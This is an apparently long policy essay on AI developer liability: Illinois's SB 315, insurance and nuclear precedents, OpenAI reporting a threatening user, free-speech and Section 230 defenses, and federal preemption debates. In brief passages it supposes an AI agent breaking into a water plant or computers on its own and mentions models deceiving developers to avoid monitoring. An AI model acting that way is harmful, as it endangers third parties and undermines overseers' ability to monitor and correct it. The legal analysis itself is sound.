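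Illinois's SB 315 requires audits and has a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation. If an auditor found that the developer had skipped the precaution promised in its framework, the developer's expected loss would rise from $20 million to $21 million. The audit requirement starts above $500 million in revenue, so it might not cover a developer this small, and it leaves out many of the companies least able to pay damages. The French developer Mistral was worth about $6 billion in mid-2025 but had annualized revenue of only about $30 million, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). SB 315 also doesn't let Illinois block a release, a power that a state could use to make the developer buy the precaution first.

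**Criminal penalties.** A fine after the disaster adds no deterrence, because the company would already have lost everything it has to damages. The threat of prison can still deter executives who have little of their own money at stake. Shavell includes criminal liability among the remedies for defendants' inability to pay full damages, though he notes that it is costly to impose. Serious crimes usually require recklessness or intent, so the threat works best on executives who know about the risk, and it may discourage others from learning about it.

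| Rule | What the $2 billion developer expects to lose by skipping the precaution | Does it spend the $50 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $20 million | No |
| Liability shield | Nothing, unless it was reckless | No |
| Strict liability | $20 million | No |
| Full insurance, if the insurer can verify care | About $200 million in higher premiums | Yes |
| Full insurance, if the insurer can't verify care | Nothing | No |
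| Audit duty with a $1 million penalty | At most $21 million | No |
| State power to block the release | The profit from the model | Yes, if the profit is over $50 million |
| Criminal penalties | $20 million, plus executives' risk of prison | Perhaps |

These arguments are theoretical, and nobody appears to have measured how any of these rules affects what AI developers spend on safety. The best measurements come from polluting industries, and Trout considers them strong evidence that judgment-proofness is real. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found in 1990 that many small companies had entered hazardous industries, apparently because they had little to lose in a lawsuit. Judson Boomhower found in 2019 that the environmental record of Texas oil and gas producers improved after the state required them to post bonds. The evidence on consumer products is more mixed, and some studies find that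 greater liability has little or no effect on safety. Customers can punish the maker of a dangerous product by buying from another company, but the victims of an AI catastrophe may never have been the developer's customers.

### Whether big developers could pay

Gabriel Weil, the Touro law professor who criticized the Illinois shield, has done the most to argue that lawsuits can reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Because a court can't collect damages after a large enough disaster, he proposes larger punitive damages after near misses, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) summarizes. Companies would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens.

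Suppose the $2 billion developer also has a 10 percent chance of a near miss that the same precaution would prevent, such as an AI agent breaking into a water plant without poisoning anyone, and that the near miss would do $10 million in damage. If a court would add $300 million in punitive damages, which the developer could afford, its expected loss from skipping the precaution rises to $51 million, and it buys the precaution. But $300 million is 30 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages are constitutional. The method also works only if near misses happen and become public, and it gives companies a reason to hide them. Mandatory incident reports would help, although SB 315 requires few reports of incidents in which nobody gets hurt.

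Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, once agreed with Weil that the industry's main problem was developers' inability to pay the damages they might owe. He changed his mind after asking which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, and that many startups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, but his figures date from 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion and was far less able to pay than it is now.

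Trout thinks competition and overconfidence matter more, and the example supports him. If executives of a $100 billion company believe the chance of disaster is 0.1 percent when it is really 1 percent, they expect to lose $20 million and skip the precaution, just as the $2 billion developer does. Higher damages don't correct a mistaken estimate of the risk. A precaution that delays a release by a month may also cost far more in lost sales than in engineers' time. Trout's evidence about AI developers is fairly thin, though. He cites press reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority.

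An insurer isn't racing to release a model, so it may judge the risk more soberly. Trout would require the few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion in coverage for specified catastrophes. He would bar them from using captives, insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company, because a captive would accept whatever risks the parent wanted to take. In the example, a $2 billion policy would raise the money at stake to $4 billion. One percent of that is $40 million, so the developer would still skip the precaution even if the premium reflected the risk perfectly. A $4 billion policy would be enough to make the precaution worthwhile.

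It isn't clear that anyone would sell developers insurance against catastrophes. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of coverage, and he expects the market to fail somewhere above $500 million. Existing policies almost always exclude nuclear harms and failures of critical infrastructure. He proposes pushing developers into forming a mutual, a nonprofit insurer they would own together, or making insurance companies offer the coverage jointly.

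Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could tell which AI companies are safer. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance alone could make companies less careful unless liability depends on verifiable safeguards. Trout concedes that pricing would be hard but says insurers can refuse to cover companies that lack specific protections, like cyber insurers that require multi-factor authentication. Independent audits would make it easier to check for those protections, so requiring both audits and insurance would work better than requiring either alone.

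### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a real case like that of Shavell's utility in 1957, when it wanted companies to build nuclear plants and the companies wanted limits on their liability. It passed the Price-Anderson Act, which is still in force and can cover new reactors until the end of 2065. The owner of each plant site must buy $500 million in private insurance. If an accident caused more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the program would contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. With the insurance and a 5 percent surcharge, about $16.3 billion would be available, and the industry would not be liable for more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Congress would decide whether to pay victims more.

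In return for the cap, owners must waive most of their legal defenses after a severe radiation release. SB 3444 would instead have given AI developers a new defense.

The system worked well in its biggest test, the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. But damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan have exceeded $90 billion, while the Congressional Research Service puts the U.S. liability limit for a similar accident involving three reactors at $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because nuclear companies don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents.

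Nuclear power also provides some of the best evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the private coverage, inspects plants and can charge more for those it considers riskier. In 1981, researchers calculated from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor. A government study had estimated once in 20,000. Trout reports that a 1992 review of actual incidents showed the insurers' estimate was closer to the real rate.

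This record doesn't prove that insurance made the plants safe, because federal officials also license and inspect them. Frontier models change much faster than reactors, and there are far fewer developers to share the bill. If only six developers joined, each would have to promise $2.5 billion to create a $15 billion pool. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes supplementing an industry mutual with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose money if a disaster happens. It also discusses making the rest of the industry pay what a bankrupt developer can't, which would give OpenAI and its competitors a financial reason to worry about one another's safety.

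### When to use rules and when to use lawsuits

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compares the two approaches by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

For harm on the scale of the Tallahassee shooting, the considerations mostly favor liability. OpenAI knows more about ChatGPT than any state agency does, it can pay damages, and the victims have already sued. If someone used a model to engineer an epidemic, the developer probably couldn't pay for the harm, and investigators might never learn which model the attacker had used. Both problems are reasons for safety rules that apply before any harm occurs. But the developer would still know more than the state, and a regulator that required the wrong precaution would waste money or create false confidence.

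Shavell (1983) concludes in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that neither liability nor safety rules are reliably sufficient alone, and that using both is generally better. Illinois's SB 315 combines them, though it lets each developer choose its precautions. Illinois could strengthen it by requiring every frontier developer to carry catastrophe insurance, including those too small to need an audit, and by letting insurers read the full audit reports.

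Such a requirement would keep some small firms out of the market. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, acknowledges that financial requirements can exclude companies whose work would have been worth the risk. Unlimited liability has a similar drawback. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI legal services, warns that liability alone can make companies too cautious when a technology is new and its risks uncertain.

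### What developers can actually do

Developers can test models for dangerous abilities, block requests for help with weapons, limit powerful models to vetted customers, protect model weights from theft and watch for misuse. Each of these precautions reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by an amount that nobody can measure well, and no precaution available today eliminates it, for $50 million or any other price. The difficulty of measuring the reduction is a problem for every rule in the table, because a court, an insurer or a regulator has to judge whether a precaution was worth its cost.

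Some risks may need safety methods that don't exist yet. Trout argues that companies invest too little in research on such methods because competitors can copy what one developer paid to discover. Damages don't fix that, and a court is unlikely to find a company negligent for failing to use a method that nobody had invented. A mutual could pay for the research and share the results among its members.

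### Reporting users to the police

One precaution already in use is reporting dangerous users to law enforcement. In March 2026, Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida, began telling ChatGPT about a breakup, and he was soon writing about rape, murder and suicide. According to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*, he wrote of his former girlfriend, "I will kill her by the end of this month." OpenAI reported him to the FBI.

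In May, federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages, and deputies went to check on the woman, who had saved screenshots of harassing messages he sent her. The deputies arrested him, and in August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and making written threats to kill. He received eight years of probation and no prison time, according to a USA Today account relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026).

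OpenAI's report may have saved the woman's life, but Zhou might never have attacked her anyway. He told ChatGPT that he had bought guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). Reporting was also slow. If Zhou set his deadline in March, it had passed weeks before the sheriff's office got the messages. The file also left out ChatGPT's replies, so a deputy reading it couldn't tell whether the chatbot had calmed him or encouraged him.

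Zhou was an easy case because he named a victim and described a plan. OpenAI's policy allows specialist reviewers to contact the police when they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Phoenix Ikner's hypothetical questions about a shooting might not have met that standard. A lower threshold would flag more people like him, but also many more harmless people.

No published figures show how often OpenAI's reports are false alarms, but simple arithmetic suggests they would be common under a lower threshold. Suppose one ChatGPT user in a million is planning a killing, and a filter catches 90 percent of such users. If it also wrongly flags one user in 10,000, it flags more than 100 innocent people for every dangerous one. Human reviewers could clear most of the innocent people, but only by reading their private conversations. Police might visit those the reviewers failed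 to clear, and people who want help with violent thoughts might stop talking about them.

Liability could lead AI companies to report even more harmless users. A company will seldom have to pay for reporting a harmless user, but OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits over the school shooting in British Columbia, whose suspect it had banned but not reported. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to prefer too many reports to too few. A law would reduce that pressure if it set a clear threshold for reporting and required companies to publish how many users they report and how many of those reports prove unfounded.

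Reporting is also likely to be less effective against catastrophes than against threats like Zhou's. Zhou told the chatbot what he intended to do, but someone making a biological weapon would more likely pose as a student or a vaccine researcher, or download a model and run it on a private computer, where no company could read the messages.

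## Whether states are allowed to set these rules

Illinois can require audits, and Florida can bring charges, only as far as federal law permits. A developer can argue that the First Amendment protects what its chatbot writes, which is a real danger to Florida's case against OpenAI and a smaller one to SB 315. It can also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that makes internet companies immune from suits over content other people provide, but that law probably doesn't protect a company whose own model wrote the text. Finally, it can argue that federal law preempts, or displaces, state law. Preemption could end much of what both states are doing, but Congress would have to pass a law first.

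### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

A state generally can't punish speech for its content. It can if the speech falls into one of a few unprotected categories, such as threats, or if the law survives strict scrutiny, which requires it to serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. States have much more freedom to regulate conduct and products, so their power over a chatbot's answers depends heavily on whether those answers count as speech, conduct or a product.

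The best-known ruling comes from the suit that Sewell Setzer III's mother brought against Character Technologies in Orlando. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, the company compared its chatbot to a video game character, which the First Amendment protects, and argued that users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, according to FIRE, a free speech group that urged an immediate appeal. She was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, and she could have changed her mind later. The company settled in January 2026, before an appeals court reviewed the question.

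Character Technologies relied on its users' rights as listeners because software has no constitutional rights and nobody at the company had written the messages. OpenAI could make the same argument. Phoenix Ikner is an unsympathetic listener, but OpenAI can also point to the hunters, novelists and students who ask about guns and shootings for lawful reasons.

TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in the Orlando case that a language model's output shouldn't count as speech, because the model generates text by statistical methods and has no human intent or expressive purpose. The clinic added that copyright law doesn't protect such text either. The copyright comparison is weak, since the First Amendment protects many things nobody can copyright, including facts.

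The argument about intent is better, but it would also allow unconstitutional laws. *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, Libertarian Guide's republication of a legal blog post, asks whether Florida could ban ChatGPT from producing criticism of Governor DeSantis. It obviously couldn't, and anyone who argues that chatbot output isn't speech has to explain why. A Georgia judge also applied ordinary free speech rules in May 2025, when ruling for OpenAI in a defamation suit by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement.

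Courts will probably treat most chatbot answers as speech. That wouldn't decide the Tallahassee cases, because people can be liable for what they say.

### The free speech defense in the Tallahassee cases

In 1997 a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a contract-killing manual that the murderer had followed. The court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect someone who intends to help criminals. The publisher had conceded that intent for the purposes of that ruling, which OpenAI will not do.

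The First Amendment therefore adds little to OpenAI's defense against the accomplice theory. The charge fails unless Florida proves that the company intended the murders, and the First Amendment would not protect the company if Florida proved that.

The defense matters more for manslaughter, which doesn't require intent. In 2023 the US Supreme Court held that a state can't punish someone for making a threat unless the speaker was at least reckless about how others would take it. Florida's culpable negligence standard is slightly lower. If a court extended the 2023 rule to ChatGPT's answers, prosecutors would have to show that people at OpenAI actually knew of the danger, so they would need the internal documents even more than they do now.

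Vandana Joshi faces a different line of cases, in which courts have usually rejected negligence suits over books, films and games that allegedly led to violence. In 2002 a federal appeals court threw out a suit by the parents of three girls killed by a classmate at a Kentucky high school. The parents had sued video game makers, a film's producers and several websites. The judges worried that free speech would suffer if companies had to pay whenever an unstable person acted on their work.

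OpenAI has said publicly that ChatGPT gave factual answers available all over the internet. That position fits these precedents well, since a state can rarely punish anyone for repeating true, public information. In an October reply reported by Law360, Joshi argued that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company's conduct. The court isn't known to have ruled on that argument.

Her argument works better for some of the safeguards she wants than for others. A system that passed worrying conversations to a human moderator wouldn't stop ChatGPT from writing anything, so a jury could find OpenAI negligent for lacking one without objecting to what ChatGPT wrote. But if she argues that ChatGPT should have refused to answer, she is objecting to what it wrote. OpenAI can reply that answering questions is all a chatbot is designed to do, and that a lawyer could present any complaint about a dangerous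 book as a complaint about its design. The judge could accept that reply to the claim about refusals and still let the claim about moderators go to trial.

### Safety documents as compelled speech

SB 315 makes developers publish documents rather than punishing any answer a chatbot gives, but the First Amendment also limits a state's power to force people to speak. Courts apply a more lenient test when a state requires a business to disclose facts about its own product. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, the information must be factual and uncontroversial, and the requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate purpose without being unduly burdensome.

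California has already won one ruling under this test. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over a state law that makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data. A federal judge refused to block the law, The American Bazaar reported. He considered the summaries factual and noncontroversial, according to AI CERTs, a training company.

A developer challenging SB 315 would reply that a safety framework, unlike a list of datasets, contains judgments about which risks are serious and how much testing is enough. The best precedent against the Illinois law is a 2024 federal appeals court decision that blocked a California law requiring online businesses to assess and report the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content. The court blocked it because it forced businesses to express opinions on a contested subject.

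SB 315 should still survive a constitutional challenge. The California reports dealt with which ideas and images were harmful to children, whereas the Illinois frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The act also lets each developer choose its own standards, which weakens it as a safety law but makes it easier to defend constitutionally. The First Amendment doesn't protect a company that lies to its customers about its product, so the ban on materially false statements has a strong legal basis.

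### Minnesota's ban on AI-made nude images

Minnesota has gone further than Illinois by holding companies responsible for what users create. Its law bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate part that the original doesn't show. Only one legislator voted against it. The law took effect on August 1, 2026, days after xAI sued to stop it.

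On September 4 Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The state could fine companies $500,000 per violation in the meantime, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*. The judge relied heavily on the fact that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which he said "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He also found that the public interest favored the state. But he didn't decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

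On October 2, four weeks after Minnesota's victory, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reported that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Courts considering such a request normally ask whether the company is likely to win, so the judges may have found xAI's constitutional argument promising, or they may only have disagreed with Frank about the delay.

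Little of this applies to Florida or Illinois. Frank's reasoning was about timing and harm, which have no bearing on a suit for damages or a prosecution. His view of the public interest is also hard to apply, because xAI didn't dispute that the state may try to curb these images. A fake nude of a real woman injures her as soon as someone sees it, but an answer about a shotgun's safety leads to injury only if the reader decides to shoot. Neither state is in the Eighth Circuit, so its decisions don't bind federal courts in Florida or Illinois.

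The reasoning about delay could help Illinois if a developer asks a court to block SB 315 before it takes effect, because the developer would already have waited longer after the signing than xAI did.

Minnesota's lawyers made two broader arguments in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). They argued first that any free speech interest in the images belongs to xAI's users, not the company, but Judge Conway had let Character Technologies assert its users' free speech interests. Their second argument, which would be more useful to Illinois, was that a company challenging a whole law before anyone has enforced it must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Under that test, someone who objected to one clause of SB 315, such as the one on summaries of risk assessments, would have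 trouble getting the audit and incident report requirements struck down as well.

### Section 230 and text that nobody else wrote

Congress passed Section 230 so that a website wouldn't be liable for everything its users post. A company gets immunity if it provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of information, and that information came from "another information content provider". Under the statute, anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing content is an information content provider.

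OpenAI would easily meet the first of these conditions but would have great difficulty meeting the last. ChatGPT wrote the answers to Ikner's questions, including its claim that three deaths would make the news, and no other person supplied them. Two of the law's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said it doesn't cover generative AI, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. Character Technologies didn't raise the defense when it tried to have the Orlando case dismissed.

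The best counterargument is that a language model only rearranges other people's writing in response to a user's request. Courts have protected software that does something similar. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Google was immune when an automatically generated search excerpt made a man appear to have been involved in a child indecency case. OpenAI could compare ChatGPT's instructions for the Remington to an excerpt from the manual.

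The comparison with Google's excerpt fails because Google copied words from someone else's page, while ChatGPT wrote new sentences for Ikner. OpenAI would have a much stronger claim to immunity if ChatGPT had only displayed a page of the manual. The defense could therefore matter for chatbots that quote websites, even if it doesn't help with the Tallahassee messages.

Plaintiffs have also avoided Section 230 by suing over design. In Minnesota's suit against TikTok, a state judge held that Section 230 didn't bar the claims because they concerned "how the app's features are designed to facilitate known harm", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (2026). TikTok mostly shows its users' videos, so it had a better claim to immunity than OpenAI does.

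If a court unexpectedly ruled for OpenAI on Section 230, though, the ruling could end Florida's prosecution as well as Joshi's suit, because the law makes an exception for federal crimes but not for state ones. Such a ruling wouldn't affect SB 315's audits, which don't depend on anything a chatbot has published.

### What the executive order can do

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can override state laws expressly or by implication. It does so by implication when it regulates a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states, when a company can't obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law gets in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve. In each case, a court looks for a federal statute or an agency action that Congress has authorized.

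President Trump's December 2025 order can't cancel a state law because it isn't an act of Congress. It created an AI Litigation Task Force under the US attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court, The Center Square reported. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and threatened some of those states' broadband funding.

The Task Force still needs a legal ground for each suit. One ground the order suggests is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that harder to prove in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs. Illinois can likewise argue that it is setting conditions for companies that do business there.

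The federal government's lawyers have one better precedent. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with the president's foreign policy, although no statute expressly forbade it. The government's lawyers could argue that frontier AI is a matter of national security and that fifty states shouldn't each have a policy on it. But the president in that case had made agreements with foreign governments, and a general wish for lighter regulation is much less likely to displace a state law.

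The Task Force isn't known to have sued Illinois over SB 315 or Florida over its treatment of OpenAI. The administration is willing to sue over new state laws, as it did this year over Minnesota's ban on prediction markets. In Florida it relied on persuasion. Its order couldn't override state law, but it helped stop the AI Bill of Rights before any court became involved.

The administration's views have since changed. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, led officials to take the security risks more seriously. The White House's SI Force has now given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That is a year before the Illinois audit requirement begins. It would be awkward for the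 Justice Department to argue in court that audits are an intolerable burden while the White House is also demanding them.

OpenAI has also based an argument on an existing federal statute, the children's privacy law that Florida cites in its civil suit. Mealey's reported that the judge who sent that suit back to state court found that complete preemption, a narrow rule about which claims belong in federal court, didn't apply. OpenAI can still argue in Highlands County that the privacy law overrides part of Florida's case, because the law bars states from imposing inconsistent liability. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2023 for state claims that match the federal rules, as Florida's seem to.

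### Congress in December 2026

For most of the year, the main federal proposals would have limited what states could do. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper wrote in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could have displaced three state laws on frontier developers.

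The draft was stricter than those laws in places. Its definition of a critical safety incident didn't require anyone to get hurt, so it could have covered some thefts of model weights that SB 315 leaves out. But it omitted cases in which a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that it would do more harm than good as written.

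In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A research institute supported the bill but wanted Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

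By December 4 there were three major proposals, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and his colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Congress has enacted none of them.

| Federal proposal | Main rules for developers | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | National rules for frontier developers | Three years of preemption |
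| FRONTIER Act, July version | Audits, incident reports and risk assessments | Uniform national standards in place of a patchwork |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Outside evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Federal approval before releasing an advanced model | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions | Stronger state laws survive |

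Unlike SB 315, all three December proposals would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican backer, because Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so Illinois would probably have its first audits before the federal system was running.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This is nearly the opposite of SB 3444, which would have shielded developers when a model caused a disaster without meaningful human intervention. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers on its own, that company could presumably recover its losses from the developer. The rule fits the Tallahassee shooting poorly, because ChatGPT answered questions, as OpenAI intended it to, and the gunman rather than the model took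 the action against Tiru Chabba.

Democrats take control of Congress in January, which makes broad preemption less likely, but a president who wants a single national standard can still veto a bill that lacks one. Any compromise could bring preemption back, and lawyers would then argue over what counts as a "stronger" state law. SB 315's audit requirement might well qualify. It would be harder to decide whether Florida's general laws on murder, negligence and deceptive advertising do, since they don't regulate AI specifically.

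### Anthropic in Springfield and in Washington

Anthropic's position on state laws has varied depending on where it lobbied. In Illinois, it opposed the liability shield and supported SB 3261, HB 4705 and SB 315. James Hartmann, its lobbyist, told House members in May that leading AI companies "should work with the state governments like Illinois" on publishing safety frameworks and test results and on reporting incidents.

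Anthropic was circulating a confidential bill in Washington that would have overridden some state laws. Politico published it on October 16. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not have needed a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

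A company can consistently support state rules until Congress acts and want a federal law to replace them then. SB 315 already partly allows for this through its clause on designated federal standards. Though narrow, the power to block a model under Anthropic's draft went beyond anything in SB 315. But a federal law that removed the Illinois audits without an equally strict replacement would undo what Anthropic had lobbied for in Springfield. Anthropic's rewritten clause will be better evidence of its position than the testimony in either place.
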